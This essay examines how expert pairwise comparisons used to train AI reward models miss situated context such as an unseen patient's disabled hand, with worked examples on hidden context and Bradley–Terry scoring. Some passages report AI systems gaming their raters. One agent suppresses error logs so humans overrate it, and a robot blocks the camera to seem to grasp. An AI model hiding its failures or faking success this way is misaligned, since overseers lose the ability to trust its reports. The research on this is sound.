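# Comparing AI outputs out of context, and what it loses of experts' judgment in real situations

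## What does an expert know in a real case that a written case leaves out?

AI developers use expert judgment to test and train their systems, and the expert often works from text alone. For example, a physician reads a short description of a patient and two chatbot answers, then marks the better answer. The physician never meets the patient, who may be fictional.

The short description is a vignette, a written case whose author has already selected the relevant facts. In a pairwise comparison, an expert marks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Some developers instead ask experts to score outputs on a rubric, a list of explicit criteria (for example, "advises the patient to seek urgent care") that they apply one by one. Developers can use either kind of judgment to train a reward model, which gives any new output a score. They then train a second model to produce outputs that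 score higher. To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually use a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Anything the experts could not consider when they compared the outputs cannot directly affect the score.

An expert with the patient in the room exercises situated judgment, which means deciding within a particular case, using what they can see, ask, remember and follow up.

### One patient, in the room and on paper

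Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *On paper it was a surgical success*, interviewed 18 specialists in Dutch hospitals about how patients' circumstances enter into treatment decisions. One surgeon described an older man with a broken elbow and upper arm. The fracture was complicated and would be difficult to operate on, though the bones were still fairly well aligned. The man also had several other illnesses, a prosthesis and a history of infections. A colleague had already advised against surgery because the arm had a good chance of healing by itself. Then the surgeon happened to see the man in person. He came in with a cane and said his other hand did not work. Because the broken arm was the only one he could use, the surgeon reconsidered whether an operation was worth the risk.

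A vignette of the same patient might run as follows:

> An older man has a complex fracture of his left elbow and upper arm, but the alignment is fairly good. He has several chronic illnesses, a prosthesis, and a history of infections. Surgical repair would be technically difficult. Is it better to operate or to let the fracture heal without surgery?

Every line of the written case is accurate, and many readers would make the same choice as the colleague. An author who knew about the other hand could add a seventh line, but someone first had to notice the cane and hear the remark. Someone who has only the written case can't examine the person or ask them questions.

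A written case also leaves out what an expert knows of the person's habits and means. The framework that Modderkolk and colleagues used defines patient context as "all that is expressed outside of the boundaries of a patient's skin" and bears on care. Its twelve headings include money, social support, competing duties and emotional state. Such facts can change which of two plans is better. Another specialist in the study described a fairly young man with a tumour who asked for surgery and a permanent stoma, when most patients of his age would try radiation and chemotherapy first. His 16-year-old son had died a few months earlier, and he wanted no more hospital visits so that he could grieve.

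A doctor also knows the local area, which vignettes seldom specify. The infections going round there affect how likely each explanation of a fever is before any test, and a prescription is of little use if the local pharmacy cannot fill it.

An expert in a real case also knows how much time there is to answer. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* covers 180 observed encounters between physicians and patients, with a median length of 6.6 minutes. A judge at a desk has no such limit, and may reward an answer that nobody could deliver in the clinic. In *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?*, Štajduhar (2026) recalls an evaluator in a blinded study who suspected that a language model had written one answer, because it was unusually long and detailed. The evaluator said such an answer would be hard to write in everyday practice,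 and gave it the highest rating.

The written case also ends at the decision, but the doctor may see the result. Half of the Dutch specialists considered a patient's circumstances essential for monitoring treatment. A geriatrician described a man in his seventies who survived the repair of an aortic aneurysm and six weeks in intensive care, a success by the usual surgical measure. Six months after his discharge, he was in a psychiatric hospital. The team had assessed only his physical resilience, although he had been taking psychiatric medication before the operation and had a previous admission.

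Experts who follow up with their patients also bear responsibility for the results. One specialist, looking back on a poor result, wondered whether he had asked enough questions and properly discussed the option of doing nothing. Someone who compares two answers to a vignette never has to face such doubts, because there is no patient to see again.

The same thing happens outside medicine. Suppose the editor of a town newspaper has two drafts of a story about a school closure. The editor knows that the paper explained the background on Tuesday, that many readers have children at the school, and that last month's headline on the subject drew complaints, so the shorter, drier draft is better for tomorrow's page. A rater who sees both drafts but knows none of this may sensibly prefer the fuller one.

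*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large collection of real editorial decisions, including which stories news sites placed on their homepages, instead of asking raters to compare texts. Because the paper studies the qualities of the text, it screens out signals from outside it, such as the time of day an item appeared. This is sound for the paper's purpose, but it leaves out part of the editor's decision, which also depends on the hour and the rest of the page.

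### Tacit knowledge and situated action

Some of what the doctor and the editor know would be hard to write down even with unlimited space. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name "tacit knowledge" to what a skilled person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist, for example, knows how to keep balance but usually cannot explain how, or explains it wrongly.

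Polanyi distinguishes two kinds of awareness. We attend to a whole, such as a face, while relying on particulars, such as the set of the eyes, without attending to them. We cannot rely on a particular in this way and attend to it at the same time, so a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Polanyi thinks medical diagnosis works the same way. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside under a teacher's guidance. *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* describes a feeling that general practitioners know well, a sudden alarm during a consultation that something is wrong with the patient, although the doctor cannot say what. Such alarms are fallible. In one study of seriously ill children covered by *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional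 and child and family factors*, acting on them could have prevented two of six missed cases, but with 44 false alarms.

Polanyi accepted that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, which helps in training, but a learner still has to discover how to coordinate them. Polanyi also described how investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice. Fuchs hesitated, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. A pairwise comparison does not require experts to explain their judgment, so it might convey knowledge they cannot articulate. But experts can recognise only what is in the material they are given, and a vignette is more like the pictures than the film.

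Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work, traced the difficulty to a stage before anyone compares solutions. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, Schön (1983) criticised the view that professionals apply scientific knowledge to choose the best means to a settled end. He argued that this view leaves out problem setting, which is deciding what the decision is, which ends matter and which means are available. Engineers can calculate how best to build a road once somebody has decided which road to build, but they can't calculate what to do if the road then destroys a neighbourhood. A physician who recognises measles can apply a standard treatment, but has none for a case that is "not in the books".

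In the case of the broken elbow, the colleague had worked out whether the bone would heal without an operation. The surgeon who met the man asked what would happen to someone with only one working hand if it healed badly. The surgeon's account shows that the choice had changed, though not that surgery was the right answer. A judge who receives a vignette and two finished answers is given a problem that someone else has already defined, and can't record that both answers address the wrong problem unless the developer provides a way to do so.

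Schön contrasted a high, hard ground, where research-based technique works well, with a swampy lowland of confused situations, where he placed the problems of greatest human concern. For a good part of medicine, the standard answer is right and a written case loses little. The Dutch specialists thought much the same, and said that context hardly matters in, for example, a tonsillectomy on a healthy 25-year-old.

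The anthropologist Lucy Suchman reached a similar point by studying how people used a large photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The designers of its computer-based help system had assumed that users act by carrying out plans. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) opens by contrasting two kinds of navigator. The European charts a course in advance and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, has a destination but no charted course, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. Suchman argued that all purposeful action, however carefully planned, is fundamentally of the second kind, which she called situated action, because its course depends on circumstances that the plan could describe only roughly.

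Plans are still useful on this account, in the way that maps are. A mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because, as Suchman points out, the traveller will also see the terrain. Doctors can do the same when they write a care plan for their own use. "Increase the dose if tolerated" is a good instruction for someone who will see whether the patient tolerates it. A judge who has only the text can't see the patient, and may well prefer a more detailed plan.

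Suchman's argument belongs to a wider dispute. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon argued against the stronger claim, made under the same label, that symbol processing is not at the heart of intelligent systems at all. The point about written cases holds whoever was right, because even a system that works entirely with symbols can lack the symbols for a useless right hand.

### Sampling situations as well as people

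The psychologist Egon Brunswik (1956) argued in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* that experiments should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Researchers choose their subjects carefully so that the results will hold for other people, but they take much less care over which tasks they set, and then generalise to situations that look nothing like the laboratory. Brunswik suggested that sampling situations may matter more than sampling people, since individuals probably resemble one another more than situations do.

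In one of Brunswik's own experiments, 25 judges rated the personal traits of 46 people from photographs, and their ratings of two of the traits had a correlation of about 0.6. The standard error, which indicates how much that correlation might change with a new sample, was 0.09 for a new set of photographs and 0.04 for a new set of judges. (He calculated the correlation slightly differently in each case, so the two errors are not exactly comparable.) Recruiting more judges reduces only the standard error for judges. By the same reasoning, a developer who hires another fifty physicians to compare answers to the same hundred vignettes learns more about physicians, but not about whether the result would hold for other cases.

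Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which researchers draw their test cases from the settings to which they want to apply the results. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe how he tried it. An experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments in 180 situations, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

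They also explain two problems with letting experimenters compose cases at will. A judge deciding on bail may consider the defendant's age, offence and ties to the community. In real courts these facts tend to go together, and when one is missing the judge has to rely on another. An experimenter who combines the facts freely can produce defendants who would hardly ever appear in court. If the experimenter also supplies every fact in every case, the experiment can't show how judges cope when one is missing. Medical vignettes can have both problems.

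Brunswik himself called representative design, in its full scope, a formidable task. Dhami and colleagues found that psychologists had widely accepted his view of the mind as adapted to its environment but made little use of the method. Fixed cases also have an advantage. When two experts disagree about the same vignette, the disagreement cannot come from their having seen different patients. Dhami and colleagues therefore leave the choice of design to informed judgment in each study.

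### Not recorded, not shown, not done

The situation can drop out at three different points between the patient and the person who judges the answer.

Some facts never enter the record. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 ward-round visits to 78 surgical patients in two hospitals and compared what people said at the bedside with what the intern wrote down. Clinicians had classed 1,230 of the spoken points as major, meaning that leaving them out could seriously affect the patient's progress or delay discharge. The interns recorded 67.6% of these correctly, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but her note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". Accuracy ranged from 35.5% for the weakest intern to 88.9% for the best.

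Outpatient notes have similar gaps. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits to US veterans' clinics with the clinicians' notes, and most of the notes left out some aspect of the visit. Both studies count only what somebody said aloud. They would miss a cane that everyone saw and nobody mentioned, so the true loss is probably larger. Notes can also record things that didn't happen. According to *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, researchers who sent actors into clinics posing as patients have reported that nearly a third of the physical examination steps in the notes never took place.

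Other facts are in the record, but the person making the judgment does not see them. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, a randomised trial, tested software that searched each patient's record for warning signs such as missed appointments, missed tests and repeated emergency visits. The software combined these with the patient's answers to a short questionnaire, which asked about difficulty getting equipment or supplies, among other things, and displayed the result in the clinician's note at the start of the visit. Someone writing a vignette makes the same kind of selection when cutting a long record down to six lines, and the judge cannot tell what the writer left out.

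Better notes and a fuller display would help with facts that nobody recorded or showed, but neither would capture skills that appear only in action, especially knowing what to ask next. Visits by disguised actors reveal this skill because each actor follows a fixed script, so every doctor can uncover the same clues. In a study of 400 such visits, internists who missed clues that a patient's circumstances were behind the medical problem were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median excess cost of $231 per visit.

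Modderkolk and colleagues broke this skill into four steps: noticing a warning sign, asking about it, finding the circumstance behind it, and changing the plan. The researchers could identify a follow-up question in 68% of the 25 cases where specialists said they had taken a patient's circumstances into account, but in only one of the nine cases where the specialists had missed something important. This difference suggests that the process tends to fail at or before the asking step. The figures do not measure how often doctors ask in ordinary practice, because the specialists chose these cases from memory.

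Adding facts to a vignette cannot restore the step of finding them, and may hide its absence. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* gives the example of a diabetic patient whose blood sugar is rising because the person who looks after them has fallen ill. Raising the insulin dose without finding this out would be a contextual error, a wrong decision caused by inattention to the patient's circumstances. If the vignette mentions the sick carer, a competent reader will probably see that it matters, and so will a good language model. But whoever wrote the vignette has already done the difficult part, which was to ask who prepares the meals. To observe that skill, a tester has to withhold the fact and see whether the reader or the model asks about it.

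## How does a comparison of two outputs become a reward, and where does the situation drop out?

Training a chatbot requires a score for any answer it might produce, including answers that no expert has compared. Most developers derive these scores from experts' votes on pairs of answers, using a method set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

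Christiano's team worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and either marked the better one, called them equally good, or said they could not compare them. The researchers excluded the pairs that contractors said they could not compare. If an expert had used that option to object that both answers addressed the wrong problem, the objection would have had no effect on the scores.

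### From votes to scores

For a chatbot, the process starts with a prompt, x, and two outputs, A and B. An expert reads all three and votes for A or B. The Bradley–Terry formula links the votes to the reward model's scores, r(x, A) and r(x, B):

> P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning the vote, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Conversely, if A wins a share p of the votes, the matching gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

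To fit r, the developer starts with a neural network whose scores mean nothing yet. For each vote, the current scores imply a probability that the chosen output would win, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.22 if the probability was 80% and 1.61 if it was 20%. The developer adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. If experts compared the same two outputs, A and B, many times and A won 80% of the votes, the total would be lowest when A's score was ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than B's.

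Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real data sets typically hold a single vote for each pair, so the network has to estimate the share from votes on similar prompts and outputs. It therefore averages over anything that differs between those cases but does not appear in the text.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the chatbot so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes a version in which the cycle then repeats with new comparisons of recent behaviour. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the votes, a method called direct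 preference optimisation. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), this method relies on the same link between votes and differences in reward, so it does not avoid the difficulties below.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that votes cannot determine the absolute level of a score, because adding five points to every output's score for one prompt changes none of the gaps between scores. A high score means that an output tends to beat its rivals, and they may all be bad.

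The size of a gap can also mislead. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone votes for the better output in both cases, so the formula gives the two improvements about the same value.

The formula does measure size correctly if a single set of values lies behind all the votes and voters make more mistakes when two outputs are close in value, exactly as σ predicts. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that many repeated votes on each pair would then reveal the values, apart from a constant. The information about size comes from the voters' mistakes, so if experts make no mistakes but have different patients in mind, the share of votes instead measures how common each kind of patient is.

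Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, report that human raters typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and they attribute part of the disagreement to facts that the prompt leaves open. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the usual method: that each person has a preference to begin with, that the task captures it, and that combining the votes recovers the true preference when people disagree.

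### What a reward can depend on

In reinforcement learning generally, a reward can be a function of a whole transition, not just of text. A transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. For the man with the broken elbow, the state would include the fracture, his illnesses and his useless other hand. The action might be to let the bone heal by itself, and the next state would include how well he could dress and feed himself two months later. A function r(s, a, s′) could then score the decision partly by its result.

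For a chat model, the state s is usually the text so far, the action a is the reply, and the next state s′ is the same text with the reply added. Since s and a together determine s′, s′ adds no information, and the reward reduces to r(x, A). The man's hand and his recovery are not in s, a or s′ unless somebody described them in the text.

A single reward function could represent the situation if the state included it. It could score surgery low for a man with two good hands and higher for a man with only one. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which every score depends on a recorded context. The paper applies it to ranking chatbots, because an overall score can hide that one chatbot is better at medical questions and another at quantitative ones.

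The first difficulty is therefore what people observe and record, not what a function can express. Pitis and colleagues treat a prompt as a partial description of what the user wants. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and if the prompt leaves this out, the rater has to guess. Christiano and colleagues noted that when an agent can observe only part of its surroundings, its reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations. Such a reward would help if the man had mentioned his hand ten messages earlier, but not if he had never mentioned it.

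### An answer that wins 80% of the votes and is worse on average

Suppose a user writes a prompt asking which painkiller to take for a sore back, without mentioning any other medicines. Output A recommends ibuprofen and output B recommends paracetamol. Ibuprofen works slightly better for most people, but it can cause serious bleeding in someone who takes a blood thinner. The values in this table are invented, and higher is better.

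| Patient | Share of cases | Value of A | Value of B | Correct vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no blood thinner | 80% | 10 | 9 | A |
| Takes a blood thinner | 20% | −50 | 8 | B |
| Average | | −2 | 8.8 | |

Suppose also that each expert is thinking of a real patient, knows whether that patient takes a blood thinner, and votes correctly. A wins 80% of the votes. The fitted gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39 in A's favour, and training moves the chatbot towards A. The penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot limits this shift but does not reverse it.

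Yet A's expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, while B's is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.8. The chatbot therefore learned the worse answer even though every expert voted correctly. Finding out about the blood thinner before choosing would raise the expected value to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6.

The problem would remain even if these experts sometimes made mistakes. At the error rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, A would win 73% of the votes for ordinary patients and almost none for patients on blood thinners, which gives it 58% overall. The gap would shrink to 0.34 but still favour A.

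### When the rater knew something that the data lack

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the votes but is not an input to the reward model. The blood thinner in the example above is hidden context. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and vote against answers about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students on low incomes. Training then removes this information, even though it is only a slight nuisance to the majority and is very valuable to the rest.

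Their main theorem shows that, given such votes, the Bradley–Terry method ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the average share of votes an output wins against the alternatives. When the scores fit the votes best, an output's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. An output that wins a larger share on average must therefore get a higher score.

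The theorem assumes unlimited votes, an equal chance of comparing any two outputs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score. Real training only approximates these conditions, so actual rankings may differ from the Borda count.

With two outputs, the Borda count follows the majority. Adding a third output to the painkiller example reveals another problem. Output C asks whether the patient takes any other medicines and then recommends the right painkiller. Suppose the delay lowers its value by half a point, to 9.5 for ordinary patients and 7.5 for patients on blood thinners. Its average value is 9.1, the highest of the three.

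But the experts already know the answer to C's question. Those whose patients take no blood thinner prefer A to C, and the others prefer B to C. A gets 80% of the votes against C, and C gets 80% against B. A's average share of the votes against its two rivals is 80%, C's is 50% and B's is 20%. A still gets the highest score because asking for the missing fact only delays a rater who already has it.

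Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe this pattern in general terms in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. An approach that is never the best for any single query can still have the highest total value, and the Borda count may not rank it first. They also prove that for any method that uses only comparisons, even unlimited, error-free ones, there is some set of values for which the trained model falls short of the best possible one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of approaches available to it. This is a worst-case result and does not establish how often large losses occur. Zhao and colleagues add that developers who already know which behaviour they want can instruct raters to reward it. In the painkiller example, developers could tell raters to favour answers that ask about other medicines.

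The Borda count can even give the highest score to an option that loses a majority vote to another. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, one option is worth 10 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise. A second is worth 3 in 90% of cases and 1 otherwise, and a third is always worth 2. The first option has the highest average value and wins 60% of the votes against each of the others. The second still gets the highest Borda score, because it wins 90% of the votes against the third.

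Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the method ranks outputs by their average value if the hidden facts shift each output's value independently and by amounts drawn from the same distribution (with a mild condition on its shape). Drug interactions are unlikely to meet these conditions, because they make one treatment dangerous and leave another almost unaffected. In the example, the blood thinner lowers B's value by one point and A's by 60.

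Giving extreme values less weight is sometimes right. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that gives full weight to the most extreme preferences may cater to a small group at everyone else's expense. That worry is reasonable when the preferences are opinions, but it doesn't justify discounting serious bleeding.

They also tested the effect of hidden context on language models. In their data, some votes picked the more helpful of two answers and others picked the more harmless. They relabelled half of the data with the language model GPT-3.5, so that nobody could tell from the prompt which standard applied. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained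 on the harmlessness votes and 25.1% for one trained on both.

The researchers also trained reward models to give a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. When votes on helpfulness and harmlessness were mixed together, the text accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that something is missing, but could not tell from it what the missing fact is. The researchers created this hidden context on purpose, so the experiment does not measure how much hidden context ordinary data contains.

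Hidden context can also affect which outputs raters see. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to prefer them. If the data does not record who voted, a reward model may give jargon a high score for everyone.

### When the rater never had the fact

Now suppose that the experts read only the prompt, as they would a vignette, so none of them knows whether the patient takes a blood thinner. An expert who correctly believes that 20% of such patients take one, and who weighs the risks, will vote for B over A. If all the experts reason this way, B wins every vote and the chatbot learns the better of the two answers. They would also prefer C to B, because they need the missing fact as much as the chatbot does.

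In this example, raters who know less about the patient provide better training data. Each of them weighs the rare disaster against the common benefit before voting, which the Bradley–Terry formula can't do afterwards. But this works only if their beliefs about the patients are right. An expert who thinks that fewer than one in 59 of these patients take a blood thinner should vote for A over B.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened. In its model, an AI agent sees the full state of its surroundings at every step. The human receives only some observations, forms a belief about the states behind them, and votes according to the expected value under that belief. The developer wrongly assumes that the human saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that, if votes are unlimited and the observations depend only on the state,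 training favours the agent whose behaviour looks best to the human.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent that can suppress error messages installs software while a human reads the log. If the human thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, an empty log looks better than one with an error, and the agent learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent looks better than a truly optimal one because it leads the human to overestimate it more. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

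The opposite fault is overjustification, in which an agent does worse at its real task to avoid being underestimated. In the software example, the agent fills the log with details that the human would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that an agent that looks best but is not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults, provided the truly optimal agent does not also look best.

A similar problem could arise in a hospital. Suppose a system listens to the ward round and writes the notes, and raters read only the notes. If the system wrote that a nauseous patient had no nausea, as an intern did in the ward-round study, the raters could not mark this as an error.

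An ordinary chatbot usually has no more access to the patient than the rater does, so there is less it could hide from the rater. As in the analysis, though, its reward depends on what the raters believed about the missing facts.

Lang and colleagues also ask whether a developer who knew exactly what the humans observed and believed could correct for this. The developer could work out from the votes the average value of all the states that could lie behind each observation, but not necessarily the value of each state. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer could learn only the average value of the two cases. A reward that strongly favours suppressing errors can therefore fit the votes perfectly. In the painkiller example, votes from experts who had read only the prompt would show that A is worse than B on average,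 but not which patients A harms.

Sometimes no such ambiguity remains. In four small simulated tests, the usual method never led to the best behaviour. A method that allowed for the human's limited view led to it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these to luck. They also acknowledge that real people don't calculate expected values over every possible state of the world, so a developer would find it hard to specify what the raters believed.

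A rater can also miss a fact that is on the page. Xing calls such comparisons "hard because hidden" rather than "hard because close". In both cases the votes may split almost evenly, and the Bradley–Terry formula then treats the two outputs as almost equal, even if one contains a serious but subtle error. In Xing's model, how strong a signal a vote carries depends on how much attention the rater gives to the relevant difference. Halving that attention quadruples the number of votes needed to identify the better output, and if raters give the difference no attention, no number of votes can identify it.

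### What more votes cannot repair

More votes reduce sampling error. With ten votes, A might win six or nine by chance, while ten thousand would put its share very close to 80%. But even ten thousand votes would not show how much worse A is than B for the other 20% of patients. Suppose A were worth 7 to a patient on a blood thinner, instead of −50. The experts would cast the same votes, because 7 is still less than 8, but A's average value would be 9.4, and A would be the better choice.

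Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context. Any method, regardless of its algorithm or the size of its network, receives the same votes in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

Labels that record how much better one output is may help when the rater knows the relevant fact. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to replace one output with another. The labellers said this took about 6–10% longer than choosing between the outputs. In predicting the amounts for new pairs, a model trained on these judgments had a squared error 56% lower than one trained on plain votes. In the painkiller example, experts who reported the size of their preference would put A one point ahead for 80% of patients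 and 58 points behind for the rest. The average favours B by 10.8 points, which is correct. This works only if the stated amounts measure real differences on a common scale.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes another kind of label. It proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread of an output's value, even if the values follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, adding labels that record whether an output reaches each of two fixed standards is enough to determine both.

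Data on what happened to patients are not a complete answer either. If doctors give ibuprofen only to patients who take no blood thinner, and the records do not mention blood thinners, ibuprofen will look safe for everyone. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) covers a general version of this problem, where a hidden fact affects both what happens next and the reward. It shows that past records alone cannot determine the reward, though they may if they contain good enough clues to the hidden fact and further conditions hold.

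More votes of the same kind therefore cannot, in general, fix either gap, and each needs a different remedy. If the raters knew the fact, the developer can ask them to record it and make it an input to the reward model, using methods described in a later section. When someone uses the chatbot, it must then be able to find out the same fact. If the raters never had the fact, asking them to write more will not help, because someone must first find it out, as the surgeon did with the man's other hand.

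## Can comparisons capture what experts cannot put into words?

Developers can ask raters to record a fact, such as that a patient takes a blood thinner, but not their tacit knowledge. Raters can still pick the better of two answers without explaining why, which was one of the original reasons for using comparisons. On this view, tacit knowledge is a reason to collect comparisons.

### The backflip

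Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can only "recognize" the behaviour they want and may be unable to demonstrate it. One test was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. People cannot easily demonstrate a movement to a machine whose body is so unlike their own, and they would struggle to define a good backflip in terms of joint angles and speeds.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers spent two hours hand-writing a formula that mainly rewarded backward rotation, with a bonus for height. The robot trained on this formula did flip, but much less elegantly than one trained on comparisons. To train the second robot, the researchers compared about 900 pairs of short clips in less than an hour, while it practised for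 the equivalent of about 70 hours in the simulator. It learned to flip, land upright and flip again.

The team used comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. The clips also had to show some movement, because with single frames the team would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

They also had to keep collecting votes as the agent changed. When they collected all the votes at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies became extremely long.

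Recognition also depends on what the rater can see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

### How much of a preference can anyone write down?

The backflip shows that votes can convey a goal that is hard to specify. Spangher and colleagues measured how often something similar happens with written work. They collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments fall into three groups: decisions to accept or reject a text, experts' selections of the best, and votes by a community. From these the researchers built 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a paper wins a prize. They treat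 each judgment as a sum:

> preference = what a program can check + what a written criterion can state + what neither captures + noise and personal taste

For a scientific paper, a program might check whether the experiments are reproducible, and a written criterion might cover whether the paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. Both might miss whether the presentation is elegant.

To estimate the parts, they trained three kinds of model on the same judgments. The first was given only the results of programs, such as whether a code change made any tests fail. The second was also given a language model's scores for the text on written criteria. The full model was given the text too, and could learn from it anything that helped predict the judgments.

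The researchers measured each model by the chance that it ranks a text people chose above one they did not. Guessing gives 0.5, so only the excess over 0.5 counts. For readers' votes on short stories, the model with written criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore explain (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of what the full model could predict. This share varies greatly between kinds of judgment:

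| Judgment | Share explained by programs and written criteria |
|---|---|
| Expert lists of the best short stories | 100% |
| Readers' votes on jokes | about 85% |
| Prizes for scientific papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of scientific papers | 61% |
| Citations of scientific papers | 58% |
| Readers' votes on short stories | 57% |

The share explained is at least 85% for each of coding, mathematics, law and journalism as a whole, although 28% remains unexplained for some coding tasks. Programs alone explain between 13% and 80%, depending on the field.

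For the story votes, finding criteria the researchers missed would probably raise the score very little. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised it from 0.607 to 0.665. Using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find, the researchers concluded that further searching would raise it only to about 0.668. Better wording of the criteria added at most 0.05 across the tasks, and a better judge at most 0.031. However, the criteria came from published guidance and language models. No expert in any of these fields wrote a rubric for the study, and an expert's rubric might have done better.

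The missing part affects which texts a model picks. In groups of papers where the two models made different choices, the full model picked the most cited paper 4.4 times as often as the model with written criteria. The researchers also had both models rank 22 stories about a necromancer. The model with written criteria favoured a scene full of dialogue, which had top marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model's top choice was a first-person account with the opposite marks. A chatbot trained on the criteria alone might therefore lack some of what readers like, though the researchers did not train one.

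They do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge, only to have ruled out several other explanations. Two of their findings are reasons for caution in attributing the gap to experts. The gap is smallest where experts select the best work and largest where a community votes, and it tends to grow with the number of people who take part. Some of it may also come from missing context. Two annotators looked at texts that scored much higher with the full model than on the criteria, and novelty was one of the qualities they noticed. The full model had learned from thousands of other texts from the same community, so its ratings may have reflected what was new there. A judge who scores one text at a time has less information about that.

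### Letting a language model explain the expert

If experts' behaviour contains knowledge they cannot state, a language model might be able to state it for them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on maths tutoring. They used extracts from real conversations with pupils in the first five years of school. Each extract ends with a pupil's mistake and is paired with the novice tutor's actual reply and a reply that an expert teacher wrote later. In one problem, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil says ten are left. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

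The researchers gave 320 extracts to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to identify the experts' thinking process. GPT-4o produced a list of eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking probing questions. For comparison, they used a three-step framework that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

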